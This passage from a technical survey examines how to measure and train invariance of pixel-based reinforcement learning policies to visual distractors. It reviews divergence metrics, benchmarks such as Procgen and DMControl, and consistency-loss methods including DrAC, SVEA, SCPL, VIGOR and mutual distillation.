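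Testers can also choose the states by hand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) studied agents that cooperate in the cooking game Overcooked. They argue that a limited number of test runs "will rarely cover all edge cases", so they wrote unit tests that each check the agent in a particular kind of situation. These tests revealed more about the agents' robustness than average reward alone. A tester of invariance could similarly list the junctions where one wrong action ends the episode and redraw each one with many backgrounds.

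These measurements require exact action probabilities. Some robot policies only produce sampled actions, and estimates of TV from samples are biased upwards. For example, if a policy picks each of two actions half the time in both renderings, the true TV is 0. With 100 sampled actions per rendering, the estimated TV averages about 0.06, and the largest estimate among 10,000 such pairs is around 0.28. The sampled maximum is therefore not a lower bound on R. Comparing two sets of actions sampled from the same rendering shows how large this error is.

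### How many independent comparisons there are

Consecutive frames of an episode look nearly alike, so they add little information about how the policy reacts elsewhere. The same is true of many renderings of one frame. If each frame contributes m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between two comparisons of the same frame, a standard approximation for the precision of the mean divides the total number by

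1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 frames, 100 renderings of each and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 comparisons give as much information as about 198 independent ones. The comparisons give even less if all the frames come from one episode.

The simplest remedy is to take one pair from each of many separate episodes. Another is to count episodes instead of pairs. If a tester runs the same check on 300 independent episodes and finds no strong reaction in any of them, then with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of episodes would fail that check. Error bars for the mean should likewise come from resampling whole episodes, not single frames.

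The number of renderings also limits what a test can show. If a test covers thousands of states but only 20 randomly chosen backgrounds, and none of the 20 causes a strong reaction, up to 14% of all backgrounds might still cause one. A claim about a training algorithm also requires testing several trained networks, because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce policies that react differently.

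### The random-convolution test

Xie and colleagues tested policies on Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. Some were trained with PPO and others with mutual distillation, which trains two policies together and penalises disagreement between them. The test changes each image after the game has rendered it, so it doesn't require access to the rendering code.

The test passes each frame through a convolutional layer with random weights. The layer replaces each pixel with weighted sums of the colour values in a small neighbourhood, using the same weights across the frame. This changes colours and fine textures but mostly leaves large shapes in place. Xie and colleagues applied 100 random layers to each of 100 consecutive frames, drawing the weights from a standard normal distribution. They computed the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions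 for the original and each altered frame.

An earlier version of their paper reports the mean divergence and its standard deviation over the 100 frames. The last column below shows the upper bound on mean TV for mutual distillation, calculated from that method's result using Pinsker's inequality, which also holds for averages.

| Game | Mean KL, PPO | Mean KL, mutual distillation | Limit on mean TV, mutual distillation |
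|---|---|---|---|
| Bossfight | 8.19 ± 0.96 | 0.32 ± 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Caveflyer | 8.60 ± 0.73 | 1.38 ± 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Fruitbot | 6.41 ± 1.25 | 1.22 ± 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Heist | 1.38 ± 0.19 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Jumper | 10.92 ± 1.80 | 0.75 ± 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Maze | 5.79 ± 1.10 | 1.44 ± 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Miner | 12.44 ± 3.28 | 2.08 ± 0.86 | 1 (no limit) |

PPO's divergence is higher in all seven games, by a factor of about 4 in maze and 28 in heist. The policies from mutual distillation may still not be close to invariant, though. In heist, their mean TV under these changes is at most 0.16, but in miner the result does not rule out any mean TV. The standard deviations measure variation between neighbouring frames, not how much the result would vary between training runs.

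The meaning of the large PPO values depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Procgen games have 15 actions. If the original distribution comes first and the altered frame makes the policy pick all 15 equally often, the divergence is at most ln 15, or about 2.7. PPO exceeds this in every game but heist, which, with this order, would mean that altered frames often make it assign very low probabilities to its original actions. With the order reversed, the same change to equal probabilities can give a far larger value. For example, the divergence would be 10.2 if the original policy gave 14 of the actions a probability of one in a million each. A policy's poor score would then be partly due to its confidence on the original frames.

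Another drawback of KL as a stand-in for R is that it can be large when TV is small. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and takes the first with probability 0.1 on the original frame and e⁻⁸³ on the altered one. The KL divergence is about 8, similar to PPO's mean in bossfight, but TV is only 0.1. Neural networks rarely produce probabilities that extreme, so this is unlikely to explain the whole table. Reporting TV next to KL would show whether the large KL values reflect large changes in action probabilities.

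The September 2025 version reports a maximum instead of a mean and calls it TV. For the game chaser, it gives 16.51 for PPO and 1.00 for mutual distillation. TV cannot exceed 1, so 16.51 must be another quantity. Omitting the factor of one half from the definition would only raise the limit to 2, but a maximum KL divergence could easily be as large as 16.51. If the 1.00 were a TV, it would be the worst possible value. Until someone confirms which quantity these figures measure, neither can be used as an estimate of R.

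### Changes that remove what the policy needs

Like shrinking or greyscale conversion, a random convolution may erase information that the policy needs. It can blur away an object a few pixels wide or make two different colours look the same. Suppose one output channel weights red by 1.4 and green by 1.2, and values above 1 are then clipped to 1. A pure red coin and a pure green wall both have the value 1 in that channel. If the same happens in the other channels, the coin is invisible against the wall.

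Other random layers roughly exchange two colour channels, which recreates the earlier colour swap when only colour distinguishes a helpful object from a harmful one.

R over the complete family of random layers is high for any competent policy. For example, a policy might always go left in one state and always go right in another. As a layer's weights shrink towards zero, the altered pictures of both states approach the same black image, so the network's outputs for them approach the same action distribution, provided that the program does not rescale the brightness afterwards. Any distribution has a TV distance of at least 0.5 from at least one of "always left" and "always right", so R is at least 0.5. A sample of 100 layers will rarely include one this extreme, but its maximum still depends heavily on which layers it contains, so the mean and quantiles are more useful here.

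A tester can check for lost information by training a separate network to predict task-relevant facts, such as the coin's position, from altered frames. If this network is nearly always right on original frames but often wrong on altered ones, even after training on them, the alteration has probably removed some of that information. Training a new policy on altered frames gives a similar check. Xie and colleagues also changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Such changes are less likely to hide an object when they are small.

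### Low divergence in a near-random policy

A random policy also has R = 0, so a low divergence has to be interpreted alongside other measurements. The table below illustrates this with three policies for the coin game. Two are the coin-only and colour-only policies from earlier. The third also responds only to colour, but weakly, going right with probability 0.52 on red and 0.48 on cyan. The two TV columns show the divergence when only the background changes and when only the coin moves.

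| Policy | Average return, both pairings | Entropy | TV, background changes | TV, coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Colour only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Nearly random | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0 |

The nearly random policy scores almost as well as the policy that follows the coin if we measure only the response to the background. Its entropy shows the problem, because it is close to ln 2 (0.693), the maximum for two actions. The last column also distinguishes the two policies, because a competent policy has to respond when the coin moves. Measuring the response to relevant changes takes little extra work because the tester already has the saved states.

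Smaller differences in entropy can also distort a comparison, because extra randomness tends to lower TV. One correction is to divide the network's raw action scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, chosen so that both policies have the same average entropy. Another is to report the share of pairs in which the most probable action changes, because dividing the scores by a positive constant doesn't affect which action is most probable. However, a tiny shift in the scores can change the most probable action when the top two are nearly equal.

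Xie and colleagues' KL table doesn't include policy entropies, so part of the difference between the two methods could come from mutual distillation spreading probability more evenly across actions. But mutual distillation also earned higher returns, which a nearly random policy would not, so near-randomness can't explain the whole difference.

### Measuring the encoder instead of the policy

Some studies test whether an encoder filters out distractors, without looking at the actions. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) introduced a "denoising factor" for this purpose and reported it beside the final return. A simple measure of this kind is the ratio

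average distance between representations of the same state in two renderings / average distance between representations of different states.

The ratio is 0 if the encoder ignores the rendering, and close to 1 if a new background moves the representation about as far as a new state does. Without the denominator, an encoder could appear more invariant just by scaling down its representations. An encoder that maps every picture to the same point is useless, and its ratio is appropriately undefined because both distances are 0.

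Freed and colleagues used nearest-neighbour probes, which examine the pictures whose representations are closest to a given picture's. The encoder has grouped pictures by what matters for the task if the neighbours show the same body position against different backgrounds, and by the distractor if they share a background but show different positions.

Xie and colleagues plotted representations of altered frames with t-SNE, a method that maps each long list of numbers to a point on a plane. The points for mutual distillation formed tighter clusters than those for PPO. These plots are weaker evidence than the KL table, because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably and the spread of a cluster depends partly on the method's settings.

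None of these measures can replace a comparison of action distributions. They can understate a policy's invariance, because the policy may ignore the part of the representation that the background affects. They can also overstate it, because even a small change in the representation caused by the background may cross a boundary where the policy switches actions.

### Benchmarks that measure return

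Most studies run the trained agent in altered environments and report its return instead of measuring divergence. Three of the four benchmarks below use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. The return for each episode in the suite is between 0 and 1,000.

| Benchmark | What varies | Usual training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours, or a video in the background, each in an easy and a hard version | One fixed, clean appearance | Mean return in the altered versions |
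| Distracting Control Suite | Background video, object colours and camera position | Often with distractors present | Mean return with distractors |
| RL-ViGen | Several kinds of visual change, including backgrounds, lighting and camera position, in movement, manipulation and other tasks | Clean appearance | Return or success rate in unseen settings |
| Procgen | Layout, objects and often the background, in 16 games | A limited number of levels, such as 500 | Mean return over the full distribution of levels |

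What a score measures depends on the training conditions. In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, the agent first sees altered colours and videos at test time, so its score measures zero-shot transfer. An agent that trains with distractors in the Distracting Control Suite can learn to ignore them, so its score measures transfer only if the test uses new distractors.

RL-ViGen broadens the range of changes. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven types of distraction, whereas most earlier work had used only background colours and videos. The tests covered six movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, such as opening a door. A wider test covers more of the family of changes over which R would be the supremum, which matters because an agent that handles new background colours may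 still fail under new lighting.

Park and colleagues report the mean and the interquartile mean over all tasks, distraction types and difficulty levels, each with a 95% interval from bootstrap resampling. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

The choice between the mean and the interquartile mean can matter a great deal. On the robot-arm tasks, DrQ-v2, SimGRL and TD-MPC2 had almost identical means of 41.0, 40.3 and 40.2, but their interquartile means were 15.7, 7.2 and 1.7. TD-MPC2 scored almost nothing in the middle half of its results, and a minority of good results produced most of its mean. On the movement tasks, the interquartile mean was higher than the mean for all nine algorithms in the comparison because it left out their worst failures. Those failures matter most for robustness, so a table of return by distraction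 type, including the worst setting, is useful alongside either average.

Researchers should also report return in the altered environments beside return in the clean one. An agent whose return falls from 900 to 700 has a larger gap than one whose return falls from 500 to 480, but it still performs better in the altered environment.

None of these scores reveals the size of R, because a rare reaction can be fatal and a frequent one harmless.

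Procgen scores are even harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues trained on the first 500 levels of each game and tested on the full distribution, but new levels differ in layout as well as appearance, as they do in CoinRun, which is part of Procgen. To test the effect of rendering, one can keep the level fixed and change only its appearance. Procgen has a setting that replaces the usual backgrounds with plain black, so each level can be run with and without its usual background. The difference in return between the two versions then reflects the change of background, not the layout.

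## Training when other renderings can be generated

A simulator that can redraw a saved state for a test can also redraw it during training. The simplest method is to train the agent on many renderings using only the reward. Other methods add a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for two renderings of the same state. These methods differ mainly in which outputs the loss compares.

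### Varying the input without requiring agreement

Domain randomisation gives the agent a different rendering in each training episode. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces visual domain randomisation to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 randomised textures, distractors, camera settings, lighting and image noise. The method is still common in robotics. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, with ranges that were not extensively tuned.

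In *VLK* (2026), randomising both lighting and camera settings during training raised a simulated humanoid robot's success rate at walking under changed lighting and camera settings from 41% to 90%. Randomising only lighting gave 87%, and randomising only cameras gave 48%. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), however, randomising camera position and table height helped robot arms more than randomising background, lighting and clutter. The best factor to randomise therefore depends on the task and the test. Table height also changes where the robot has to move, so the gain from randomising it does not come from ignoring irrelevant features.

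Domain randomisation does not directly reduce R, because an agent can earn the same reward by ignoring the background or by learning a separate good policy for each one. In Slaoui and colleagues' grid world, for example, the agent sometimes switched between two optimal paths. Randomisation also makes the task harder to learn, because the network has to discover what earns reward while the images keep changing.

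### Agreement between features

Slaoui and colleagues avoided this difficulty by letting the agent act in only one rendering, f. For each state it visited, they also drew a second picture in a randomly chosen rendering g. If z(o) is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer for picture o, their loss is

L = L_RL + λ × average of ‖z(f(s)) − z(g(s))‖².

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains every layer up to the last hidden one, but only L_RL trains the output layer. If the features are identical in all renderings, the actions must be too, so R is 0. Constant features would also make the penalty zero, but the agent could earn little reward with them, so L_RL discourages them.

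Their 2019 experiments compared this method with domain randomisation. The first trained three DQN agents on CartPole with a coloured background. The normal agent saw only white backgrounds, the randomised agent trained on many colours, and the regularised agent acted on white backgrounds and was trained with the feature penalty. The colours came from either one eighth or one half of the RGB cube.

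With one eighth of the cube, the randomised agent learned more slowly than the other two. With one half, it also reached a lower score. The regularised agent learned about as fast as the normal one in both cases, and its scores stayed high across the colours. Its value estimates also varied less. Averaged over ten training runs, their standard deviation across backgrounds was 3.7, compared with 6.2 for the randomised agent and 10.1 for the normal one.

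The second experiment used PPO in CarRacing, a driving game in which part of the background could take any colour. The randomised agent failed to learn. The regularised agents learned the task and drove well on a wide range of backgrounds, and the larger of two values of λ gave better generalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave only a small improvement on new colours. The experiment shows that a consistency loss can succeed in a setting where varying the input alone does not. Randomisation does not fail in general, since the robots described above benefited from wide randomisation in 2026.

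*Network Randomization* (2019), by Kimin Lee and colleagues, also regularises features, but creates the second picture by applying a random convolution to the first, so it needs no access to the rendering code. However, one kind of change may not suit every task. In a later comparison on the 16 Procgen games, the method's average test score was 22% lower than plain PPO's.

### Agreement between action probabilities and values

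That comparison comes from *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020). Data augmentation means altering the finished picture, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. The paper first shows why adding altered pictures to PPO's training data can go wrong.

PPO collects actions with an old version of the policy and then updates the policy several times. It weights each action by the ratio

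π_new(a|o)/π_old(a|o).

Before PPO's first update, the current and old policies are identical, so the ratio of their action probabilities on the same picture is 1. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the original picture o and 0.05 on an altered picture o′. If the update uses o′ in the numerator and o in the denominator, the ratio is already 0.1, although the policy has not changed. The ratio can also be arbitrarily large. PPO then treats the effect of altering the picture as a change in the policy.

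Their algorithm, DrAC, uses only original pictures in the PPO objective. The altered ones appear in two penalties:

G_π = KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o′))

G_V = (V(o) − V(o′))².

The agent maximises the PPO objective minus α(G_π + G_V), where α sets the strength of the penalty. G_π trains the policy's weights, and G_V trains the value function's weights. Of the losses so far, G_π is the closest to R because it compares action distributions directly. A small G_π keeps TV small, but only on average over the states and changes in the training sample.

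The table shows average scores on unseen Procgen levels, with PPO's score in each game set to 100. The four augmented versions used the best of eight kinds of image change for each game.

| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 |
| Altered pictures in the PPO objective | 131.3 |
| Value penalty only | 115.4 |
| Policy penalty only | 126.6 |
| Both penalties (DrAC) | 138.1 |

Either penalty alone did worse than plain augmentation, which trains on altered images without a penalty. Using both penalties did better than plain augmentation by 7 points, less than the reported standard deviation of about 10. The penalties mattered more when the image change was hard to learn from. With greyscale images or random convolutions in the games Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, plain augmentation scored far below PPO, while DrAC matched or exceeded PPO.

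The choice of image change mattered more than the choice of loss. DrAC scored 103.4 when it picked a change at random for each update, and 139.7 when it learned during training which change produced the best returns.

Raileanu and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of saved pictures and compared the resulting action distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL. The divergence averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for plain augmentation and 0.16 for the version of DrAC that chose its own image changes. Plain augmentation, which does not penalize disagreement, therefore achieved two thirds of DrAC's reduction relative to PPO.

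These penalties average over randomly drawn image changes, whereas R depends on the worst one. *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) came closer to training on the worst case. A generator network restyles each image to resemble a different group of images from the agent's experience. The generator learns to maximize the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions for the original and restyled images, while the policy learns to keep it small. The agent outperformed PPO and plain augmentation in many Procgen games.

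To preserve the content, the generator must also be able to turn the restyled picture back into the original. A colour swap is also reversible, so this requirement does not guarantee that the change is irrelevant. Where colour matters to the task, such a swap greatly changes a good policy's actions, so the search may favour it.

### Agreement between action values

Many agents for continuous control learn action values, Q(o, a), from their own later estimates. After an action earns reward r and leads to picture o₂, the training target is

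y = r + γ max Q_target(o₂, a₂),

where the maximum is over the next action a₂, and Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the network. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identified two reasons why augmentation disrupts this process.

The first is a noisy target. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, and the copy values the next picture at 50 in its original form but at 30 after a random convolution. The target is then 50.5 or 30.7 for the same action in the same state. The network learns from these inconsistent targets, and its errors enter later targets through the copy. Taking a maximum can make this worse because it favours overestimates. If two actions are equally good and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the larger estimate is on average 5 too high.

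The altered pictures can also dominate training. An agent that has not yet learned to act in the original rendering must also fit a much more varied set of pictures, which makes its estimates worse for both the original and the altered pictures.

Their method, SVEA, computes y from the original next picture only. It then trains the values for the original current picture o and its altered version o′ towards that same target:

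½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(o′, a) − y)².

This loss updates the encoder and the layers that compute Q. The policy network shares the encoder but learns only from original pictures, and its gradients do not reach the encoder. SVEA therefore makes the policy more invariant only indirectly, by changing the features the policy receives.

Hansen and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. The baseline, DrQ, shifts pictures by a few pixels. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) explains that DrQ does this for both current values and targets. The table gives success rates in the training environment and in 25 new ones with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

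| Method | Reach, training | Reach, new | Push, training | Push, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolutions | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolutions | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Naive augmentation hurt training in the easier task, reaching for a mark, but still improved performance in new environments. Agents trained with it hardly learned the harder task, pushing a cube. SVEA kept nearly all of the training performance in both tasks and transferred best.

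The kind of image change still mattered. On five DeepMind Control tasks with new colours, SVEA's average return was about 890 whether it trained with random convolutions or with random overlays, which blend the image with an unrelated photograph. With new video backgrounds, it averaged 848 with overlays but 687 with convolutions. Overlays look more like a video background than the colour changes produced by convolutions do. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) applies one of the two at random to each batch.

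Whether the policy should also learn from altered pictures is less settled. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) computes the targets from unaltered pictures, as SVEA does, but gives altered pictures to both the value function and the policy. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this change with better stability and generalisation across a broader range of augmentations.

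### SCPL: agreement in several places at once

SVEA can make action values agree across renderings while the features still differ, and the policy network takes those features as input. Sun and colleagues found that the actions of SVEA agents still diverged strongly between training and test renderings. Their algorithm, SCPL, therefore combines losses on the values and features with a direct penalty on the policy. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and action values from stored experience. Each update has four steps.

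1. **Alter the picture.** The agent takes a stored picture o and creates an altered version o′ with a random convolution or overlay.

2. **Make the values consistent.** As in SVEA, the values of o and o′ learn from the same target. SCPL also computes how strongly each pixel affects the estimated value, keeps the most influential pixels and blacks out the others. A further loss penalises the difference between the value of the full picture and that of the masked one, for both o and o′. These losses update the encoder and the value function.

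3. **Predict what happens next.** From the features of the current picture and the action, two small networks predict the reward and the features of the next picture. They do this for the original and the altered pictures, and the errors also train the encoder.

4. **Make the policy consistent.** The policy learns from the original picture as in SAC, with an added penalty of β × KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o′)). This step updates only the policy network, which has to learn to ignore whatever differences the encoder leaves between the two pictures.

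Steps 2 and 3 impose less agreement than they may appear to. The masks in step 2 show which pixels the value function already uses, which may be the wrong ones. If an agent relies on the timer in Sonic, its mask will keep the timer. In step 3, the altered picture's features are used to predict the features of an altered next picture, not those of the original. The two versions share the reward and the prediction network, but no term in this step directly compares their features.

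In the hard video setting of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, SCPL's average return over five tasks was 853, compared with 145 for SAC, 467 for SVEA and 747 for SGQN, an earlier method that also uses saliency maps. Sun and colleagues used three training runs per task.

They also added the parts of SCPL to SAC and measured the return in the same setting.

| Parts added to SAC | Average return | Gain over the previous row |
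|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | – |
| Value consistency | 733 | 588 |
| Value and policy consistency | 819 | 86 |
| All parts (adds the dynamics module) | 853 | 34 |

Value consistency accounts for 83% of the total gain of 708, policy consistency for 12% and the dynamics module for 5%. The policy penalty helped in all five tasks, by 31 to 139 points, but an agent with no explicit penalty on its action distributions came within 14% of the full method's return.

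Each part's share of the gain depends on the order in which the parts are added. The dynamics module adds only 34 points when added last, but on its own it raised SAC from 145 to 403. The policy penalty might also have added more if it had come first, but Sun and colleagues did not report SAC with that penalty alone. The row for value consistency combines altered pictures, shared targets and saliency masks. SVEA, which has the first two but not the masks, scored 467, so much of the 588 probably comes from ordinary augmentation.

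Policy invariance may still matter even if the policy penalty contributes little. The policy shares its encoder with the value function, so the value losses may already have made its actions more consistent. To test this explanation, the study would need to report the divergence between action distributions next to the return in each row, and vary the policy penalty while holding everything else fixed.

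### Agreement between predictions in a world model

Step 3 of SCPL predicts only one step ahead, to improve the encoder. Some agents also use predictions to choose their actions. TD-MPC2, for example, learns a world model that predicts features and rewards for a sequence of possible actions. If a new background distorts the initial features, each prediction builds on features that already contain errors, and the errors can grow along the sequence.

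VIGOR, which Park and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses this problem. It divides each training batch in half. One half receives a weak change, a shift of a few pixels, and the other half receives the same kind of shift followed by a random overlay. The agent then learns from two consistency losses:

- From a weakly or strongly altered first picture, the world model predicts features several steps ahead. The loss compares each prediction with the features of the weakly altered picture that the agent really saw at that step.
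- The encoder produces features for a weakly and a strongly altered version of the same picture. The loss penalises the distance between them after rescaling both to length 1.

In both cases, the weakly altered picture is a fixed reference. Gradients flow only through the branch that processes the strongly altered picture, so the loss pulls that picture's features towards those of the more familiar one. Unlike SCPL's dynamics module, VIGOR compares predictions from strongly altered pictures with a nearly clean reference.

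Park and colleagues trained each method ten times for the zero-shot tests described earlier. On the DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR's mean return was 778, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2 and 752 for SRM, the best competing method. On the robot-arm tasks, VIGOR's mean return was 132, compared with 40 for TD-MPC2 and 92 for SRM. VIGOR's lead over SRM on the arms is 44% by the mean but only 16% by the interquartile mean, so a minority of very good results produced much of it. Adding VIGOR to DreamerV3, another world-model agent, raised its mean return from 635 to 768 on the control tasks and from 64 to 98 on the arms.

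Park and colleagues removed parts of the method in a smaller test with two tasks from each benchmark.

| Version | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770 | 211 |
| Without the prediction loss | 734 | 111 |
| Without either loss | 627 | 79 |
| Weak changes only | 690 | 113 |
| Strong changes to every picture | 399 | 149 |

Without the two losses, the agent reached only a third of full VIGOR's return on the arms, even though it still saw strongly altered pictures, so variation alone was not enough there. Applying strong changes to every picture halved the return on the control tasks, which fits Hansen and colleagues' warning about altered pictures dominating training.

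*Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Ha and Kim, 2025) also pairs weak and strong changes, but uses a discriminator, a network trained to identify which of the two changes produced a given set of features. The encoder learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart. On its own, this can make the two collections of features look alike without matching them state by state. For example, the features of a coin on the left under one change could coincide with those of a coin on the right under the other. Kim and colleagues add predictions across the two versions, which tie each altered picture to its own action and next state. They compared their method only with algorithms published up to 2021, so how it compares with current methods is unknown.

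### Large robot models

Recent robots often use vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn from demonstrations first, and sometimes from reinforcement learning afterward. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) tested where altered images help in the reinforcement learning stage. They trained two VLA models with PPO and blended random photographs into the images only during updates, so the robot always acted on clean images.

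The table shows success rates for one of the models, π0.5, on 1,662 test tasks with changed textures, lighting, object layouts, cameras and sensor noise.

| Altered pictures during PPO updates | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Value function only | 81.7% |
| Policy only | 4.3% |
| Both | 0.1% |

The collapse fits Raileanu and colleagues' analysis, because the policy chose its actions from clean pictures but the update evaluated them on altered ones. Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that PPO then clipped, or limited, too many of its updates. They stopped the policy-only run after 100 of the planned 300 rounds because its success rate was still falling.

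The gain from altering only the value function's input is harder to explain by invariance. The large pretrained part of the model was frozen, so the value loss could not change the features the policy used. Grooten and Vanschoren argue that the policy benefited from better estimates of each action's advantage. A method can therefore improve transfer without a loss that penalizes the policy for acting differently across renderings.

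The success rate of the second model, GR00T N1.5, stayed at 66.0% with blended photographs but rose to 76.0% with small image shifts for the value function. These results come from single training runs. Repeated evaluations varied by less than two points, but this does not show how much a second training run would differ.

Other 2026 methods train a robot model to produce consistent actions across renderings while it learns from demonstrations. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) pairs two camera views of the same physical state with one demonstrated action, and penalises differences between the model's action predictions for the two views. This worked better than training on the same variety of views without the penalty, and the benefit depended on pairing the views correctly. *PICA-WAM* (2026) applies the idea to models that predict future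 video as well as actions. It imposes invariance only on the part that produces actions, because the video part needs information about the background to generate it.

### How these methods fail

An image change may remove information the task requires. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a small VLA model on demonstrations with colours shifted by any amount around the colour wheel. In simulation, this appeared to work. On one set of tasks, a coloured spotlight reduced the ordinary model's success rate from 81% to 0%, while the augmented model's rate stayed at 79%.

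The researchers then had a real robot pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The ordinary model succeeded in 78.8% of trials without the spotlight, and the augmented model in at most 48.8%, about the rate expected from picking a ball at random. The augmented model had learned to ignore colour, a problem that a benchmark in which colour never matters would have missed. When Watanabe and colleagues varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but left the hue unchanged, success rose to 95.0%, and to 88.8% under the spotlight.

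Training also gives little protection against kinds of change it did not include. Slaoui and colleagues trained CartPole agents on half of the colour cube and tested them on greys from white to black. Both the regularised and the randomised agents did poorly on the darker greys, which lay outside the training range. Agents trained with SCPL drove an average distance of 643 without a collision in the clear noon weather of their training simulator, 564 on a wet noon and only about 250 in three sunset conditions. Some of that drop may come from slippery roads, but the large difference between noon and sunset suggests lighting was a major cause. VIGOR agents still had difficulty with unseen camera rotations, which, unlike an overlay, move every object in the picture.

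Too strong a penalty can prevent learning, because a uniformly random policy incurs no penalty. Suppose that learning to follow the coin would raise the return by 0.4 but would at first raise the average KL between renderings by 0.5. With a penalty weight above 0.8, staying random would then score higher on the combined objective. When Slaoui and colleagues penalised differences in the network's outputs in CartPole, a larger weight made scores more consistent across colours but harmed training. They did not see this trade-off when they penalised differences in the last hidden layer instead. One can check for the problem by plotting the return in the original rendering for several penalty weights, and reject any weight that lowers it noticeably.

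Finally, a consistency loss compares the policy's outputs with each other, not with the correct action. Suppose the coin is on the right, and the policy moves right with probability 0.2 in the original picture and 0.8 in an altered one. If the original is the fixed reference, the penalty pulls the 0.8 down towards 0.2, which lowers R but also lowers the return in the altered picture. The reward normally corrects the policy's action in the original picture later, but this may take a long time in states the agent rarely visits. Demonstrations, where they exist, avoid the problem because they give both pictures the same correct action as a target.

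## Training two policies to agree when other renderings are unknown

Every method in the previous section needs a second picture of the same state, so someone has to decide in advance how the pictures may differ. Mutual distillation avoids this by training two policies side by side and penalising them for choosing different actions given the same picture. The hope is that the two policies pick up different irrelevant features, so that training them to agree makes each rely less on its own.

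Ying Zhang and colleagues introduced the technique for image classification in 2018 and called it deep mutual learning. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Meta-Representation Hypothesis*, applied it to PPO agents that play from pixels. That paper was the first version of *Representation Convergence*, and a later version calls the algorithm MDPO.

### The algorithm

1. Two networks start from different random weights. Each plays the game and collects its own batch of experience.
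2. Each network computes the ordinary PPO loss on its own batch.
3. Each adds a penalty for disagreeing with its peer on the same picture o, which for the first policy is α × KL(π_2(·|o) ‖ π_1(·|o)).
4. Gradient descent lowers the average of the two losses, and the cycle starts again.

With the peer's probabilities fixed, the penalty raises or lowers each action's score in proportion to the gap between the probabilities the two policies give that action. If a policy goes left with probability 0.7 and its peer with 0.4, the penalty's gradient with respect to the score for left is 0.3α, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers that score.

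This penalty compares two policies on one picture, whereas R compares one policy's actions across two pictures of the same state, so the penalty doesn't measure R. Two copies of the colour-only policy from the coin game have a penalty of 0, although R is 0.90 for both. Conversely, in the empty grid, a policy that always goes up first and one that always goes right first disagree completely at the start, even if both ignore the background and have R = 0.

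The triangle inequality gives one connection. If the TV between the two policies is at most d on every picture in the family, then

R_1 ≤ R_2 + 2d.

For example, if R_2 = 0.05 and d = 0.02, R_1 is at most 0.09. This bound helps only if one policy is already nearly invariant, and training enforces agreement only on the pictures the agents collect.

### How one policy could correct the other

Xie and colleagues use the coin game to explain the expected benefit. In policy A's data, the background colour predicts the coin's position. In policy B's data, the coin can appear on either side of the agent with either background colour, so a policy that follows the colour does badly there.

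The table gives a numerical example of this argument. Each policy follows its chosen cue with probability 0.95, and the four combinations of colour and coin position are equally common in B's data. The penalty is the average KL divergence on B's pictures.

| Cue that the policies follow | Total return, B's data break the pairing | Penalty | Total return, both see the pairing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
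| Both follow the coin | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| A follows the colour, B the coin | 1.90 | 1.3 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Both follow the colour | 1.45 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |

When the pairing does not hold in B's data, only the first row has both the highest return and no penalty. A loses nothing if it stops using the colour, while B would lose 0.45 if it started using it.

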